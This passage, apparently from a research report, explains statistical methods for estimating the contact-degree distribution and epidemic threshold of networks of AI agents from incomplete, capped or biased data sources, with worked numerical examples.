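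Tool servers pose the same problem. A provider with 10% of all accounts could in principle count every server that each of its customers calls, but it would see only about a tenth of the accounts that call each server. It could therefore measure the number of servers per account accurately but undercount the accounts that call the most popular servers by a factor of about ten.

Few real data sources cover a random sample of agents. Stumpf and Wiuf distinguish random samples from regions of a network, such as all the servers in one country, and a company's agents are a region. They may contact one another much more than they contact outsiders, in which case the company's logs include a larger share of their contacts than the thinning formula would give. But the company can't tell from its logs whether there are larger hubs elsewhere.

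### Capping contacts and splitting identities

A cap on recorded contacts lowers the recorded degree only of agents that exceed it. Suppose 99% of agents have 4 contacts and 1% are hubs with 200. If a source records at most 100 contacts per agent, each hub is recorded with 100. The mean degree falls by about a sixth, from 5.96 to 4.96, while the second moment falls by 72%, from 415.84 to 0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 115.84. The ratio of the second moment to the mean therefore falls from 69.8 to 23.4.

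This calculation assumes that the other agents' recorded degrees stay fixed. This holds for in-degrees when the cap applies to incoming links, because each missing link lowers another agent's out-degree, not its in-degree. In an undirected graph, a link missing from a hub may also be missing from the agent at the other end. The 990 ordinary agents would then have about 3 recorded contacts each instead of 4, and the second moment would be about 110.

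Splitting a hub into several identities does more damage than the cap, even if the source records every contact. An orchestrator that starts a new session for each job could appear as a different agent each time. Suppose the source records each hub as 20 identities with 10 contacts each, and again leaves the other agents' degrees at 4:

| | True population | Hubs split into 20 identities |
|---|---|---|
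| Apparent agents | 1,000 | 1,190 |
| Mean degree | 5.96 | 5.01 |
| Second moment | 415.84 | 30.1 |
| Ratio | 69.8 | 6.0 |

The ratio of 6.0 implies an epidemic threshold of 0.166, almost the same as if every agent had exactly 5.96 contacts, so splitting the hubs hides nearly all of their effect on spreading. Holding the other degrees at 4 assumes that no ordinary agent dealt with two identities of the same hub. If some did, their contacts would be overcounted.

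Researchers who map the internet have the same difficulty. Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues note in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* that one router, a machine that forwards internet traffic, can appear under several addresses.

### Merging agents into a false hub

The opposite error is to record many agents as one. Suppose a different population has 1,000 agents, each with exactly 4 contacts. The mean degree is 4, the second moment is 16 and there are no hubs. Now suppose 100 of these agents run under one account, and their 400 contacts are all different agents outside the account.

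If the source lists accounts, it shows 900 agents with 4 contacts each and one with 400. The mean rises only from 4 to 4.44, but the second moment rises from 16 to 193.6, and the ratio of the second moment to the mean rises from 4 to 43.6. The calculated epidemic threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.023, so a population without hubs would seem far more vulnerable than it is.

Like a shared account, a missing name can merge several agents into one node, as with the "unknown" label that Price and colleagues had to exclude from their Moltbook graphs. Treating an account's agents as one node may still be reasonable in a study of spreading if they share a memory, because an instruction that reaches one of them can reach them all. The researcher should still report how many agents the node contains.

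Merging and splitting can happen in the same dataset. A log might give each session of one orchestrator its own identity while recording a hundred separate agents under a shared account name. The mean degree could then look reasonable even though the data contain only false hubs and miss all the real ones.

### Sampling by activity and by following links

Sources that sample events over-represent busy agents, as in the earlier example of randomly sampled tool calls. If an agent's activity is proportional to its number of contacts, the share of sampled agents with degree k is

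k · P(k) / ⟨k⟩

In the running example, hubs are 1% of the population but would make up 34% of the sample. If the source included all the contacts of each sampled agent, the mean degree would appear to be 69.8 and the second moment about 13,400, which is 32 times its true value.

A service's search function can introduce this bias too. *Assessing the Bias in Communication Networks Sampled from Twitter* (2012) compared two of Twitter's interfaces for collecting messages about political protests. The search interface over-represented the more central users and inaccurately represented activity at the edges of the network. The bias was greater for mentions than for retweets.

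Following links from one agent to the next also favours hubs, because more links lead to them. In a breadth-first search, an investigator might start with one compromised agent, list its contacts, then list theirs, and so on. Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran (2010) analysed this method in *On the bias of BFS*. On a randomly wired network, the search at first finds agents with a probability proportional to their degree, so the measured mean degree is again the true second moment divided by the true mean. When they used it on Facebook, the average user appeared to have about 324 friends, but the true figure was about 94.

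The bias shrinks as the search covers more of the network and disappears once the search covers all of it. Changing the order in which the search visits contacts doesn't reduce the bias on a randomly wired network. In simulations, the bias was worse when well-connected nodes tended to link to one another.

Even one step of link-following has a large effect. Suppose a researcher picks each agent with probability p = 1%, then adds all their contacts. According to Zhang and colleagues, an agent with k contacts enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(k+1), because either it or one of its contacts must be among the first picks. This is 4.9% for an agent with 4 contacts and 87% for a hub. The sample would contain about 57 agents with an average of 34 contacts each.

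Two errors can also cancel out in the mean. If a source finds agents with probability proportional to their degree but records only 8.5% of their contacts, the measured mean will be 5.96, the true value, but the second moment will be about 103, a quarter of its true value. A correct mean is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the distribution is right.

### Hiding or creating a heavy tail

Some researchers want to know the shape of the distribution as well as its moments. A network is scale-free if the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^−γ, where γ is a constant. This power law implies a heavy tail, in which a few nodes have very many links.

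*Subnets of scale-free networks are not scale-free* (Stumpf, Wiuf and May, 2005) shows that the degrees of nodes randomly sampled from a scale-free network don't follow the full network's power law. The distortion is greatest among nodes with few links. If the power law's exponent, γ, is 2, 61% of nodes in the full network have exactly one link. In a 10% sample that keeps only links between sampled nodes, 79% of the nodes have no links left, and 74% of the others have exactly one.

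The tail keeps its slope, so a researcher could still recognise the power law from high degrees alone. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), for example, analyses only degrees above a chosen minimum. But the slope does not indicate how large the hubs are, because the sample contains only about 10% of each sampled hub's links. The distortion is slight at high coverage (above about 80% of nodes for γ = 3).

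Low coverage can also make a network without hubs look scale-free. In a randomly wired network, most nodes have close to the average number of links, so the degree distribution has a peak. *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* explains that the peak disappears if the observed mean is below 2. If agents had 15 contacts on average and a source recorded 10% of them, the observed mean would be 1.5, and the number of agents would fall steadily as the number of contacts rose from one. A steady decline is therefore not enough evidence of hubs.

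Path-tracing can make a network appear to have a power-law degree distribution when it doesn't, even if the tracing covers the whole network. Internet researchers map routers with traceroute, which lists the routers along the path to a destination, and their maps appeared to show a power law. In *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements*, Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2002) tested the method on an artificial network of 100,000 randomly linked nodes, with an average of 15 links each and no large hubs. They traced the shortest paths from one source to 1,000 destinations and kept only the links on those paths. The resulting degrees closely resembled a power law, and the distribution still had a long tail when they used ten sources.

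The false tail arose because the paths missed most links far from the source, not because they favoured well-connected nodes. Paths leave the source across almost all of its links, but a distant node may lie on only one path, which reveals just two of its links. Nodes near the source therefore look like hubs.

Achlioptas and colleagues proved that this happens even on random networks where every node has the same number of links. If each node has 15 links and a researcher traces paths from one source to every other node, then by their formula 78% of nodes would appear to have one link, and only about 0.5% would appear to have all 15.

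It isn't clear how many sources are enough to remove the bias. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) cites experiments that led some researchers to think a large set of sources would at least distinguish scale-free networks from networks whose nodes have similar degrees. Achlioptas and colleagues cite simulations of power-law networks in which the number of sources needed grew in proportion to the mean degree.

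A contact study could repeat this mistake by planting a phrase in one document and recording only the first route by which the phrase reached each agent. Recording every route would avoid part of the problem, but the study would still miss contacts that never carried the phrase.

Lakhina and colleagues suggest two tests for this bias that don't require knowing the true network. One checks whether the best-connected nodes are close to the sources, and the other whether the degree distribution changes with distance from the sources. Two of the internet maps they examined showed both signs. Neither sign proves bias, since a researcher may have started from real hubs, but data that show both are a poor basis for conclusions about the whole network.

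### Checking each source

Most sources have more than one of these problems, so researchers should run every check that applies:

| Distortion | Sources at risk | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Links missing at random | Sampled traces; crawls with request limits | Collect everything for a short period and compare; use the service's own count of withheld records, if it gives one |
| Agents missing | One provider's or one firm's records; crawls that can't see silent accounts | Look for agents that others contact but that have no records of their own |
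| Capped contacts | Moltbook comments; any interface that returns a limited number of results | Look for many agents or posts at exactly the same maximum; compare stated totals with the number collected |
| Split identities | Session logs; payment wallets; traces with inconsistent agent names | Recount by login, owner or source of funds, and see whether the largest degrees change |
| Merged identities | Provider accounts; shared wallets; logs with missing names | Look for one identity working in several places at once; recompute the second moment without it |
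| Sampling by activity | Samples of tool calls; search results | Draw agents at random from a full account list and compare their mean degree |
| Following links | Incident investigations; crawls that move from one account to its contacts | See whether the mean degree of newly found agents falls as the search grows |
| Path-tracing | Planted phrases or requests followed from a few starting points | See whether the best-connected agents are near the starting points; repeat from different ones |

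## Estimating the true degree distribution from a sample

If a source loses contacts at random and the researcher knows what share it keeps, they can estimate the mean and second moment of the true degree distribution with a few lines of arithmetic. The full distribution is much harder to recover, because populations with very different degree distributions can produce nearly the same data.

### Correcting the mean and the second moment

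Take the population in which 990 agents have 4 contacts and 10 have 200, and a source that records each link with probability p = 10%. Random loss multiplies the mean by p and the average of k(k − 1) by p², so the correction divides by the same factors:

1. Divide the observed mean by p. Here 0.596 becomes 5.96.
2. Average k(k − 1) over all 1,000 agents, using the recorded degrees and counting agents with no recorded contacts as zero. This gives 4.0988.
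3. Divide by p², which gives 409.88.
4. Add the corrected mean. The result is 415.84, the true second moment.

These figures are averages over many samples, and how far a single sample differs from them depends on how the source loses links. If the source drops each link independently, every hub still appears, each with about 20 recorded contacts, and the corrected second moment is typically off by about 13%. If the source covers a random 10% of agents and only the contacts among them, the result depends mostly on how many hubs the sample includes. On a randomly wired network, the corrected second moment would be about 5 with no hubs, close to the true value with one, and over 800 with two.

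An error in p biases the estimate of the second moment about twice as much as that of the mean, because the second-moment correction squares p. If the true coverage is 10% but the researcher believes it is 12%, the estimated mean is 17% too low and the estimated second moment is 30% too low.

Dividing each agent's recorded degree by p and then averaging the squares overestimates the second moment, giving 469 instead of 416, because squaring also counts the random scatter in the recorded degrees. The relative error is larger without hubs. If every agent had 4 contacts, the true second moment would be 16, but this method would give 52.

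Dividing by p is also a crude way to estimate one agent's degree. At 10% coverage, a hub with 200 contacts would get an estimate of 200, give or take 42, while an agent with 4 contacts would get a multiple of 10, such as 0, 10 or 20. *Estimation of Vertex Degrees in a Sampled Network* (Ganguly and Kolaczyk, 2017) describes an alternative that averages the possible true degrees, giving more weight to those that are common in the population and likely to produce the recorded number. In the running example, this method would correctly assign 4 contacts to an agent recorded with one. But it requires the degree distribution, so a researcher who doesn't have the distribution must estimate it first.

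In many sources, the number of agents missed completely is unknown. The mean then can't be corrected this way, because there is no total to divide by. The ratio of the second moment to the mean can still be corrected, because leaving those agents out doesn't change it. Subtracting 1 from the observed ratio of 7.88, dividing by p and adding 1 gives 69.8, the true value. A researcher who only wants the epidemic threshold therefore doesn't need to know the population size.

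### Recovering the whole distribution

Zhang and colleagues treat the full distribution as an inverse problem, meaning that they work backwards from a record to whatever produced it. Let N be the list of true counts (how many agents have 0 contacts, 1 contact and so on) and N* the list of recorded counts. On average,

N* = P N

where each entry of the matrix P is the probability that an agent with a given true degree appears with a given recorded degree. P depends only on how the source samples, so a researcher who knows the sampling method can write it down without knowing anything about the network.

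If the source records every contact of each agent it covers, recorded degrees are correct and the researcher only has to divide each count by the share of agents covered. The difficulty arises when the source also loses contacts. Suppose that no agent has more than two contacts and the source keeps each contact with probability 10%. Then P is:

| | True degree 0 | True degree 1 | True degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
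| Recorded degree 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Recorded degree 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Recorded degree 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

If 200 agents have no contacts, 500 have one and 300 have two, the source would on average record 893 agents with none, 104 with one and 3 with two. Working backwards from these averages recovers the true counts exactly. An agent with two contacts has a 0.01 chance of having both recorded, so the 3 agents recorded with two contacts imply 3 / 0.01 = 300 such agents. Those 300 account for 54 of the 104 agents recorded with one contact. An agent with one contact has a 0.1 chance of having it recorded, so the other 50 imply 50 / 0.1 = 500 agents with one contact.

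Now suppose that, by chance, the sample has 6 agents with two recorded contacts instead of 3, and 101 with one instead of 104. About one sample in twelve would have 6 or more agents with two recorded contacts. The 6 agents give an estimate of 600 agents with two actual contacts, of whom 108 would be expected to have only one recorded. Only 101 agents have one recorded contact, so the estimated number with one actual contact is (101 − 108) / 0.1 = −70.

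Recording three agents at the wrong degree moved the estimates by hundreds, because inversion divides the number of agents at the highest recorded degree, here 2, by p². If the highest degree were 10, it would divide by p¹⁰, which at p = 0.1 multiplies any error in that number by 10 billion. The corrections also alternate in sign, so the estimated distribution swings up and down from one degree to the next. Zhang and colleagues show these swings on a random network of 100 nodes, even with 60% of the nodes sampled.

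Their solution is to look for counts that fit the record reasonably well and also look like a plausible distribution. It minimises

Σ (expected count − recorded count)² / variance + λ Σ (N_k − 2N_{k+1} + N_{k+2})²

subject to two constraints: no count can be negative, and the counts must add up to the known number of agents. The first sum measures the misfit to the record. The second is a penalty for roughness, which is zero when the counts at neighbouring degrees lie on a straight line. The number λ sets how much smoothness matters, and the method chooses it from the data by estimating the prediction error for different values.

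Applied to the unlucky sample above, the constraints and the penalty have these effects:

| Contacts | True number of agents | Plain inversion | No negative counts | No negative counts, strongest smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 470 | 437 | 280 |
| 1 | 500 | −70 | 0 | 333 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 563 | 387 |

Requiring the estimated counts to be non-negative removes impossible values but reduces the error only a little. Smoothing reduces it more, even though the true counts don't lie on a straight line.

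Smoothing could distort the estimated degree distribution of an agent population. A thousand copies of one product that all use the same three tools would create a spike at degree 3, and the penalty would spread that spike over neighbouring degrees. The running example has two spikes, at 4 and 200, and nothing between them. A researcher who knows that one product dominates the data could estimate the distribution for its copies separately and smooth only the rest.

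### Tests on three social networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on groups of users from the social networks Friendster, Orkut and LiveJournal, whose true degrees they knew. They drew 30% of the users in each group at random, kept only the links among them, and repeated this 20 times. They measured error as the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distributions. A gap of 0.42 means that, for some degree, the estimated share of users at or below it is wrong by 42 percentage points. The table gives the range of median gaps across three groups from each network:

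| Network | Users per group | Gap in the raw sample | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendster | 5,748–7,097 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.014–0.022 |
| Orkut | 22,059–31,018 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.010–0.018 |
| LiveJournal | 3,757–5,131 | 0.27–0.30 | 0.043–0.064 |

The improvement is large, but hubs barely affect this measure. In the running example, an estimate that left out all ten hubs would have a gap of only 0.01, as good as the best result in the table, but would miss 96% of the second moment.

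Zhang and colleagues also test the second moment more directly, by bounding the threshold in a standard epidemic model without assuming random wiring. The threshold lies between 1/√(⟨k⟩(N − 1)), where N is here the number of agents, and 1/√⟨k²⟩, which is between 0.013 and 0.049 for the running example. On all three social networks, the corrected distributions gave accurate bounds, unlike the raw samples. So the method did recover the second moment there, for groups with thousands of users and smoothly declining degrees.

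The tests also had advantages that a contact study may lack. The samples were truly random, and the researchers knew the sampling rate and the number of users. In their simulations on artificial networks, they report fairly good results at sampling rates as low as 10%, but they also set the maximum degree to 1.1 times its true value. Someone studying deployed agents wouldn't know the largest hub's degree that closely.

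### Estimating in-degree

For sources that record only some of the incoming links, Antunes and colleagues estimate the in-degree distribution in two parts. For low and medium degrees, they use the same penalised inversion as Zhang and colleagues. They found plain inversion impractical. In one of their examples, the matrix's condition number, which measures how much inversion can magnify errors, was about 4 × 10^74.

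The penalised inversion fails for hubs, but hubs are easier to estimate individually. A node with 1,000 incoming links will have close to 100 of them in a 10% sample, with a typical error of about 10%. For a hub with 200 links, the error is about 21%. For large k, the share of nodes with more than k incoming links is therefore roughly the share with more than pk in the sample, where p is the fraction of links sampled.

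Antunes and colleagues tried this on artificial networks and two real ones:

- On artificial networks of about 100,000 nodes, with 20% sampled, inversion recovered most of the distribution, with some bias in the share of nodes that had no incoming links. Rescaling recovered the tail.
- On Amazon's network of product recommendations, with 15% sampled, the two pieces together covered the whole distribution.
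- On a citation network of 34,546 physics papers, with 10% sampled, inversion overestimated the numbers at low degrees. Rescaling still fitted the tail very well, but a version that assumed a power law matched only its far end.

They conclude that sampling 15% to 20% is enough to recover the full distribution. A contact study would most naturally use this to estimate how many accounts call each tool server. If a provider has 15% of all accounts and sees 3,000 of them on one server, rescaling gives an estimate of 20,000. But a provider's customers aren't a random sample of accounts, and the estimate would be far too high for a server that the provider recommends to them.

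A theoretical result seems to contradict the 15% to 20% figure. *On Set Size Distribution Estimation and the Characterization of Large Networks* (Murai, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2012) proves that with a heavy-tailed distribution, large hubs and less than half of the links sampled, the data contain almost no information about the true in-degree distribution. The paper assumes that nodes with no sampled incoming links are invisible, and in that case even the average in-degree cannot be estimated. Its lower limit on the error includes a term that scales as ((1 − p)/p)^k, where p is the fraction of links sampled and k is a node's in-degree. At 25% sampling this is 3^k, or about 3.5 billion for a node with 20 incoming links. Above 50% sampling, the term shrinks as k grows.

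They checked this on a network of Enron emails, where the most-contacted person had 1,383 correspondents. With 25% of links sampled, increasing the number of observed people from 5,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the error. With 90% sampled, observing more people reduced the error at low degrees but not in the tail.

The two results are compatible because Antunes and colleagues add information that isn't in the sample. They assume that the numbers of nodes and links are known or can be estimated, and that the distribution is smooth. Murai and colleagues note that when the data contain little information, any gain in accuracy comes from what the researcher assumed beforehand. The accuracy of a full distribution estimated from a 15% sample therefore depends on the smoothness assumption, and collecting more agents at the same coverage won't change that. With a complete list of agents, even without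 their contacts, researchers could at least recover the mean.

### Estimating coverage from two sources

All of these corrections require p, which most real sources don't report. We can estimate p from two overlapping sources with the method biologists use to count fish, in which they mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that a company's traces list 400 contacts, its storage logs list 300, and 60 contacts appear in both. The traces contain 60 of the 300 contacts in the storage logs, or 20%. If they contain 20% of all contacts too, the total is 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. The general formula is

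estimated total = (contacts in A × contacts in B) / contacts in both

By the same reasoning, the storage logs cover 15%. Together the sources list 640 different contacts, so about 1,360 appear in neither.

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 20% either way (95% interval roughly 1,600 to 2,400), so the traces' coverage could be anywhere from 17% to 25%. The second moment depends on the square of coverage, so this uncertainty alone allows values that differ by a factor of about 2.3.

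A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the sources are independent, so that appearing in one makes a contact neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. Busy links are more likely to appear in almost any log. Suppose there are really 4,000 contacts, of which 1,000 are busy and 3,000 are quiet:

| | True number | In source A | In source B | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
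| Busy contacts | 1,000 | 280 | 200 | 56 | 1,000 |
| Quiet contacts | 3,000 | 120 | 100 | 4 | 3,000 |
| All together | 4,000 | 400 | 300 | 60 | 2,000 |

Within each row the sources are independent and the formula works. Combining the rows gives the same 400, 300 and 60 as before, and an estimate that is half the true number. Splitting contacts by activity and adding up the estimates would fix this, if the logs record how busy each contact is. But the estimate for quiet contacts depends on an overlap of only 4, so a difference of one or two would change it by hundreds or thousands.

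Sources that tend to record different contacts cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Most customers may use only one model provider, so two providers' records could overlap much less than independent samples would. If there were 2,000 contacts but the overlap was 20 instead of 60, the estimate would be 6,000. Failed matches also inflate the estimate. If a third of the 60 shared contacts appear under different names in the two logs, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 3,000.

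A third source helps to detect these problems, because each pair of sources gives a separate estimate of the total. If the three estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one pair isn't independent. Agreement is weaker evidence of independence, since all three sources could be more likely to record the same busy links. Adding more logs also won't reveal contact that none of them can record, such as text a person copies from one agent's window to another's.

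### Fitting the tail

Hubs are rare, so even a good sample contains few of them, and researchers often fit a curve to the high degrees to describe the rest. Three forms matter most here, each giving the share of agents with degree k up to a constant:

- **Power law**, k^−γ. Doubling the degree always divides the share by the same factor, so very large hubs remain possible.
- **Log-normal**, (1/k) · exp(−(ln k − μ)² / 2σ²). The logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. The tail can be heavy, but it eventually falls faster than any power law.
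- **Truncated power law**, k^−γ · e^(−λk). The curve resembles a power law up to degrees of about 1/λ and then drops quickly. This λ is separate from the smoothing parameter above.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, describe a standard procedure for choosing among such forms:

1. Find the minimum degree above which a power law fits best, and estimate the exponent from the agents above it.
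2. Test whether a power law could plausibly have produced those degrees. They reject it if the test's p-value (unrelated to coverage) is below 0.1.
3. Fit the other forms to the same agents.
4. Compare how probable each fitted form makes the data, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

A power law that passes the second step may still not be the best description, because a log-normal can pass too. Across 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and other fields, Broido and Clauset found that the log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48% and worse in 12%, with 40% undecided. The truncated power law fitted better than the pure one in 56%, but it can't fit worse because it includes the pure power law as a special case.

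"Scale-free networks are rare" graded the evidence in each network and found the strongest kind in only 4%, while 49% met none of its definitions of scale-free. Strong evidence required an exponent between 2 and 3, a power law that was plausible for at least 50 nodes, and no alternative that fit better.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, responded to an earlier version of that study and reached a different conclusion using a looser definition of a power law. They argue that real data are never perfectly clean, so they allow any shape at low degrees and slow deviations from the power law in the tail. Even preferential attachment, the textbook process in which new nodes favour well-connected ones, doesn't produce a pure power law. They classified a network as power-law if three different estimators all gave an exponent below 5, a limit they describe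 as arbitrary. Of the undirected networks they examined, 49% met this definition.

Much of the dispute is about definitions, and Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, argues that adjusting the terminology would remove much of the controversy. The network collections also differ, since Voitalov and colleagues used only networks with more than 1,000 nodes. Other analyses have not settled the dispute. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* attributes many apparent departures from power laws to the limited size of the data. *Beyond the Power Law* (2023) reanalysed Broido and Clauset's data with a different test and found more than 300 degree sequences consistent with a power law. Incomplete sampling makes power laws even harder to tell from other forms, according to *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024).

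A contact study doesn't need to settle how common scale-free networks are. None of these collections consists of language-model agents, so the share of scale-free networks in them is weak evidence about agents. The epidemic threshold of a finite population also depends on how large its hubs are, regardless of how its degree distribution is classified.

### Why the exponent shouldn't be extrapolated

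Voitalov and colleagues point out that no finite set of degrees can establish the shape of the tail beyond those degrees. This matters more for agents than their 49% figure. A distribution can look flat for thousands of observations and still have a power-law tail containing only a few in ten thousand nodes. They also cite a network growth model with the opposite problem: its degrees look like a clean power law until the network has about 10^17 nodes, although its limiting distribution isn't a power law.

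Suppose a study measures the degrees of 1,000 agents, finds that a power law with exponent 2.5 fits well, and sees no degree above 100. The researcher wants the second moment for a population of several million agents. These assumptions about the unseen part of the tail are all compatible with the data:

| Assumption | Mean | Second moment | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power law stops at 100 | 1.80 | 13.9 | 0.13 |
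| It continues to 10,000 | 1.93 | 148 | 0.013 |
| It continues to 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1,490 | 0.0013 |
| A truncated power law with 1/λ = 200 | 1.78 | 17.8 | 0.10 |

The mean hardly changes, but the second moment varies by a factor of more than 100. A better method of fitting would not help. By Voitalov and colleagues' rule of thumb, a truncated power law like the one in the last row is hard to distinguish from a pure one in samples smaller than 200^1.5, or about 2,800 agents.

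The number of contacts an agent can have is probably limited, partly because each message takes compute to process, but shared resources may have much higher limits than individual agents. These limits are better evidence of how large a hub can get than a fitted exponent is. A cap on the number of contacts recorded can also make a power law look truncated.

Some samples are too small to fit a distribution to. The running example has only ten hubs in the whole population, and a curve fitted to ten points would mostly reflect chance. Listing the ten degrees would be more informative.

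### Reporting an estimate

A corrected second moment needs an interval, but the bootstrap, the usual way to compute one, can be badly misleading. It repeatedly draws agents from the sample, recalculates the estimate each time and reports the range. If the sample contains no hubs, none of the redrawn samples will either. For example, if a researcher records every contact of 100 random agents from the running example and finds that each agent has 4, the bootstrap interval for the second moment will run from 16 to 16.

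A better interval allows for hubs that the sample missed. If 3% of agents were hubs, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. If each of those hubs had 200 contacts, the second moment would be about 1,200. The researcher could report a range of 16 to 1,200, assuming no agent has more than 200 contacts. This range is very wide, but it includes the true value of 416. Its width also shows that finding the hubs would be more useful than sampling another hundred agents at random.

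Because the result depends so much on assumptions, a study should publish enough for others to change them:

- the recorded degree counts before any correction, as far as privacy rules allow;
- the estimated coverage, how the researcher obtained it, and the second moment at both ends of its interval;
- whether the total number of agents is known, estimated or assumed;
- the smoothing method and the maximum degree it allowed;
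- the second moment under each form of tail that the data don't rule out, with the largest degree assumed in each case;
- the share of the second moment that comes from the ten most connected agents.

The last figure is easy to compute and shows how much the estimate depends on a few agents. In the running example it is 96%, and each hub a study missed would lower the estimated second moment by about 10%.

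## Estimating degrees when only totals are published

Corrections for incomplete samples start from a contact count for each recorded agent, but many publishers release only totals, such as the number of agents and the average number of contacts, or the number of calls each tool server received. These totals constrain the degree distribution, but often too loosely to be useful.

### What the mean leaves open

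Suppose a researcher knows only two things about the running example: it has 1,000 agents, and they have 5.96 contacts on average. The second moment has a lower limit because evening out the contacts always reduces it. Two agents with 8 and 4 contacts have squares that add up to 80, but if both had 6, the squares would add up to 72. The minimum therefore comes when the agents are as equal as possible, with 960 agents at 6 contacts and 40 at 5:

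0.96 × 36 + 0.04 × 25 = 35.56

The upper limit follows from the size of the population:

1. No agent can have contact with more than the 999 others, so k is at most 999.
2. Multiplying both sides by k shows that k² is at most 999k.
3. Averaging over all agents, the second moment is at most 999 × 5.96, or about 5,954.

No real graph has a second moment of 5,954, because every agent would need either 999 contacts or none, and an agent with 999 contacts is linked to everyone, so no other agent could have none. *Sum of squares of degrees in a graph* (Ábrego, Fernández-Merchant and colleagues, 2008) gives the exact maximum for any number of nodes and links. When links are scarce, the maximum comes from linking as many nodes as possible to every other node. The running example has 2,980 links, enough for two agents with 999 contacts and a third with 985, while the rest have 2 or 3 each, which gives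 a second moment of about 2,975.

Second moments consistent with this mean can therefore differ by a factor of more than 80, so the epidemic threshold could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.168.

### Adding a few more numbers

Now suppose the publisher adds that the top 1% of agents hold 33.6% of all contacts. Ten agents then share about 2,000 contacts, an average of 200 each, and the other 990 share 3,960, an average of 4. Evening out the contacts within each group gives the new lower limit:

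0.01 × 40,000 + 0.99 × 16 = 415.84

This limit equals the true value only because the running example has no variation within either group. In a real population, the true value would be higher.

The upper limit falls to about 1,953. A graph that reaches it has one agent with 999 contacts, one with 969, and 998 with 4 each. Its top ten agents still have 2,000 contacts in total, but two of them have nearly all of these.

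Two more figures would settle the matter in this example:

| Published figures | Second moment at least | Second moment at most | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents and mean | 35.56 | 2,975 | 0.002–0.168 |
| Also the share held by the top 1% | 415.84 | 1,953 | 0.003–0.014 |
| Also the largest degree, 200 | 415.84 | 1,192 | 0.005–0.014 |
| Also the share held by the top 10%, 39.6% | 415.84 | 415.84 | 0.014 |

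The third row uses the simple rule that the second moment can't exceed the largest degree times the mean, so the limit for a real graph is lower. In the last row, the top 10% hold 2,360 contacts, including 360 held by the 90 agents just below the top ten. Those 90 average 4 contacts, and so do the 900 agents below them, so all 990 must have exactly 4. In a real population, the same four figures would leave a range of possible values.

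### Filling in the links by maximum entropy

Another approach is to estimate the missing links themselves. Suppose three agents made 60, 30 and 10 calls in a month, and that the calls went to three tool servers: 50 to a ticket tracker, 30 to a document store and 20 to a forum. Each server shows every agent what the others have written. At least two patterns of use fit these totals:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
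|---|---|---|
| Agent A (60 calls) | 50 to tickets, 10 to forum | 30 to tickets, 30 to documents |
| Agent B (30 calls) | 30 to documents | 20 to tickets, 10 to forum |
| Agent C (10 calls) | 10 to forum | 10 to forum |
| Pairs of agents that share a server | A and C | A and B, B and C |
| Mean number of contacts | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Second moment | 0.67 | 2 |

Agent B has no contacts in the first pattern and the most contacts in the second.

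Maximum entropy is a rule for choosing among such possibilities. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible graphs:

S = −Σ P(G) ln P(G)

Here P(G) is the probability assigned to graph G, and the sum runs over all possible graphs. Of the probability distributions that match the known totals, the rule picks the one with the highest entropy. In their review *Reconstruction methods for networks*, Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues (2018) explain that this choice adds the fewest assumptions beyond the totals. According to *Network Reconstruction via Jeffreys Prior under Missing Sufficient Statistics* (2026), the rule still underlies most reconstruction methods.

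The simplest version applies the idea to the entries of the table and has an easy solution:

estimated calls = agent's total × server's total / grand total

| | Tickets | Documents | Forum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Agent B | 15 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| Agent C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The sums are right, but every agent now uses every server, so all three agents have contact with one another. The second moment is 4, twice that of the second pattern and six times that of the first. This version is useless for estimating degrees, because in a population of 1,000 agents the same formula would give every agent 999 contacts, as long as each agent and at least one such server had some calls.

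A better version also uses the total number of links, here the number of agent–server pairs with at least one call. The probability that agent i uses server j is

p = z·s·t / (1 + z·s·t)

where s is the agent's total, t is the server's total, and z is a constant chosen so that the expected number of links is correct. The second pattern has five links. Given that number, the formula expects agents A, B and C to use 2.2, 1.8 and 1.0 servers, close to the true 2, 2 and 1. But it assumes that busier agents use more servers, an assumption that would fail for the x402 wallets that made millions of payments to a single recipient.

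Published data on agents don't yet support even this kind of estimate. Stein's download counts give totals for servers but not for agents, and downloads are a poor proxy for calls. Stein also used the addresses that requested PyPI downloads to estimate that about half of tool use is in the United States, but country totals don't distinguish one agent from another. Without a total for each agent, maximum entropy would treat all agents alike, which assumes that their degrees don't differ.

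### How well reconstruction worked for banks

Bank regulators have faced this problem for decades. They needed to know which banks dealt with each other to predict how one bank's failure would affect others, but they often knew only how much each bank had lent and borrowed in total.

In *The missing links*, Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017) tested seven reconstruction methods on 25 financial networks from 13 jurisdictions. They had the real links for every network but gave the methods only each institution's totals. The data were confidential, so participants in each jurisdiction ran the same code on their own data and shared only summary statistics and scores. Model providers could test reconstruction methods on agent networks in the same way.

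Different methods recovered different features:

- **Which links exist.** A method that uses as few links as possible scored best on 17 of the 25 networks. The exceptions included the three densest, where 80% to 98% of possible links existed.
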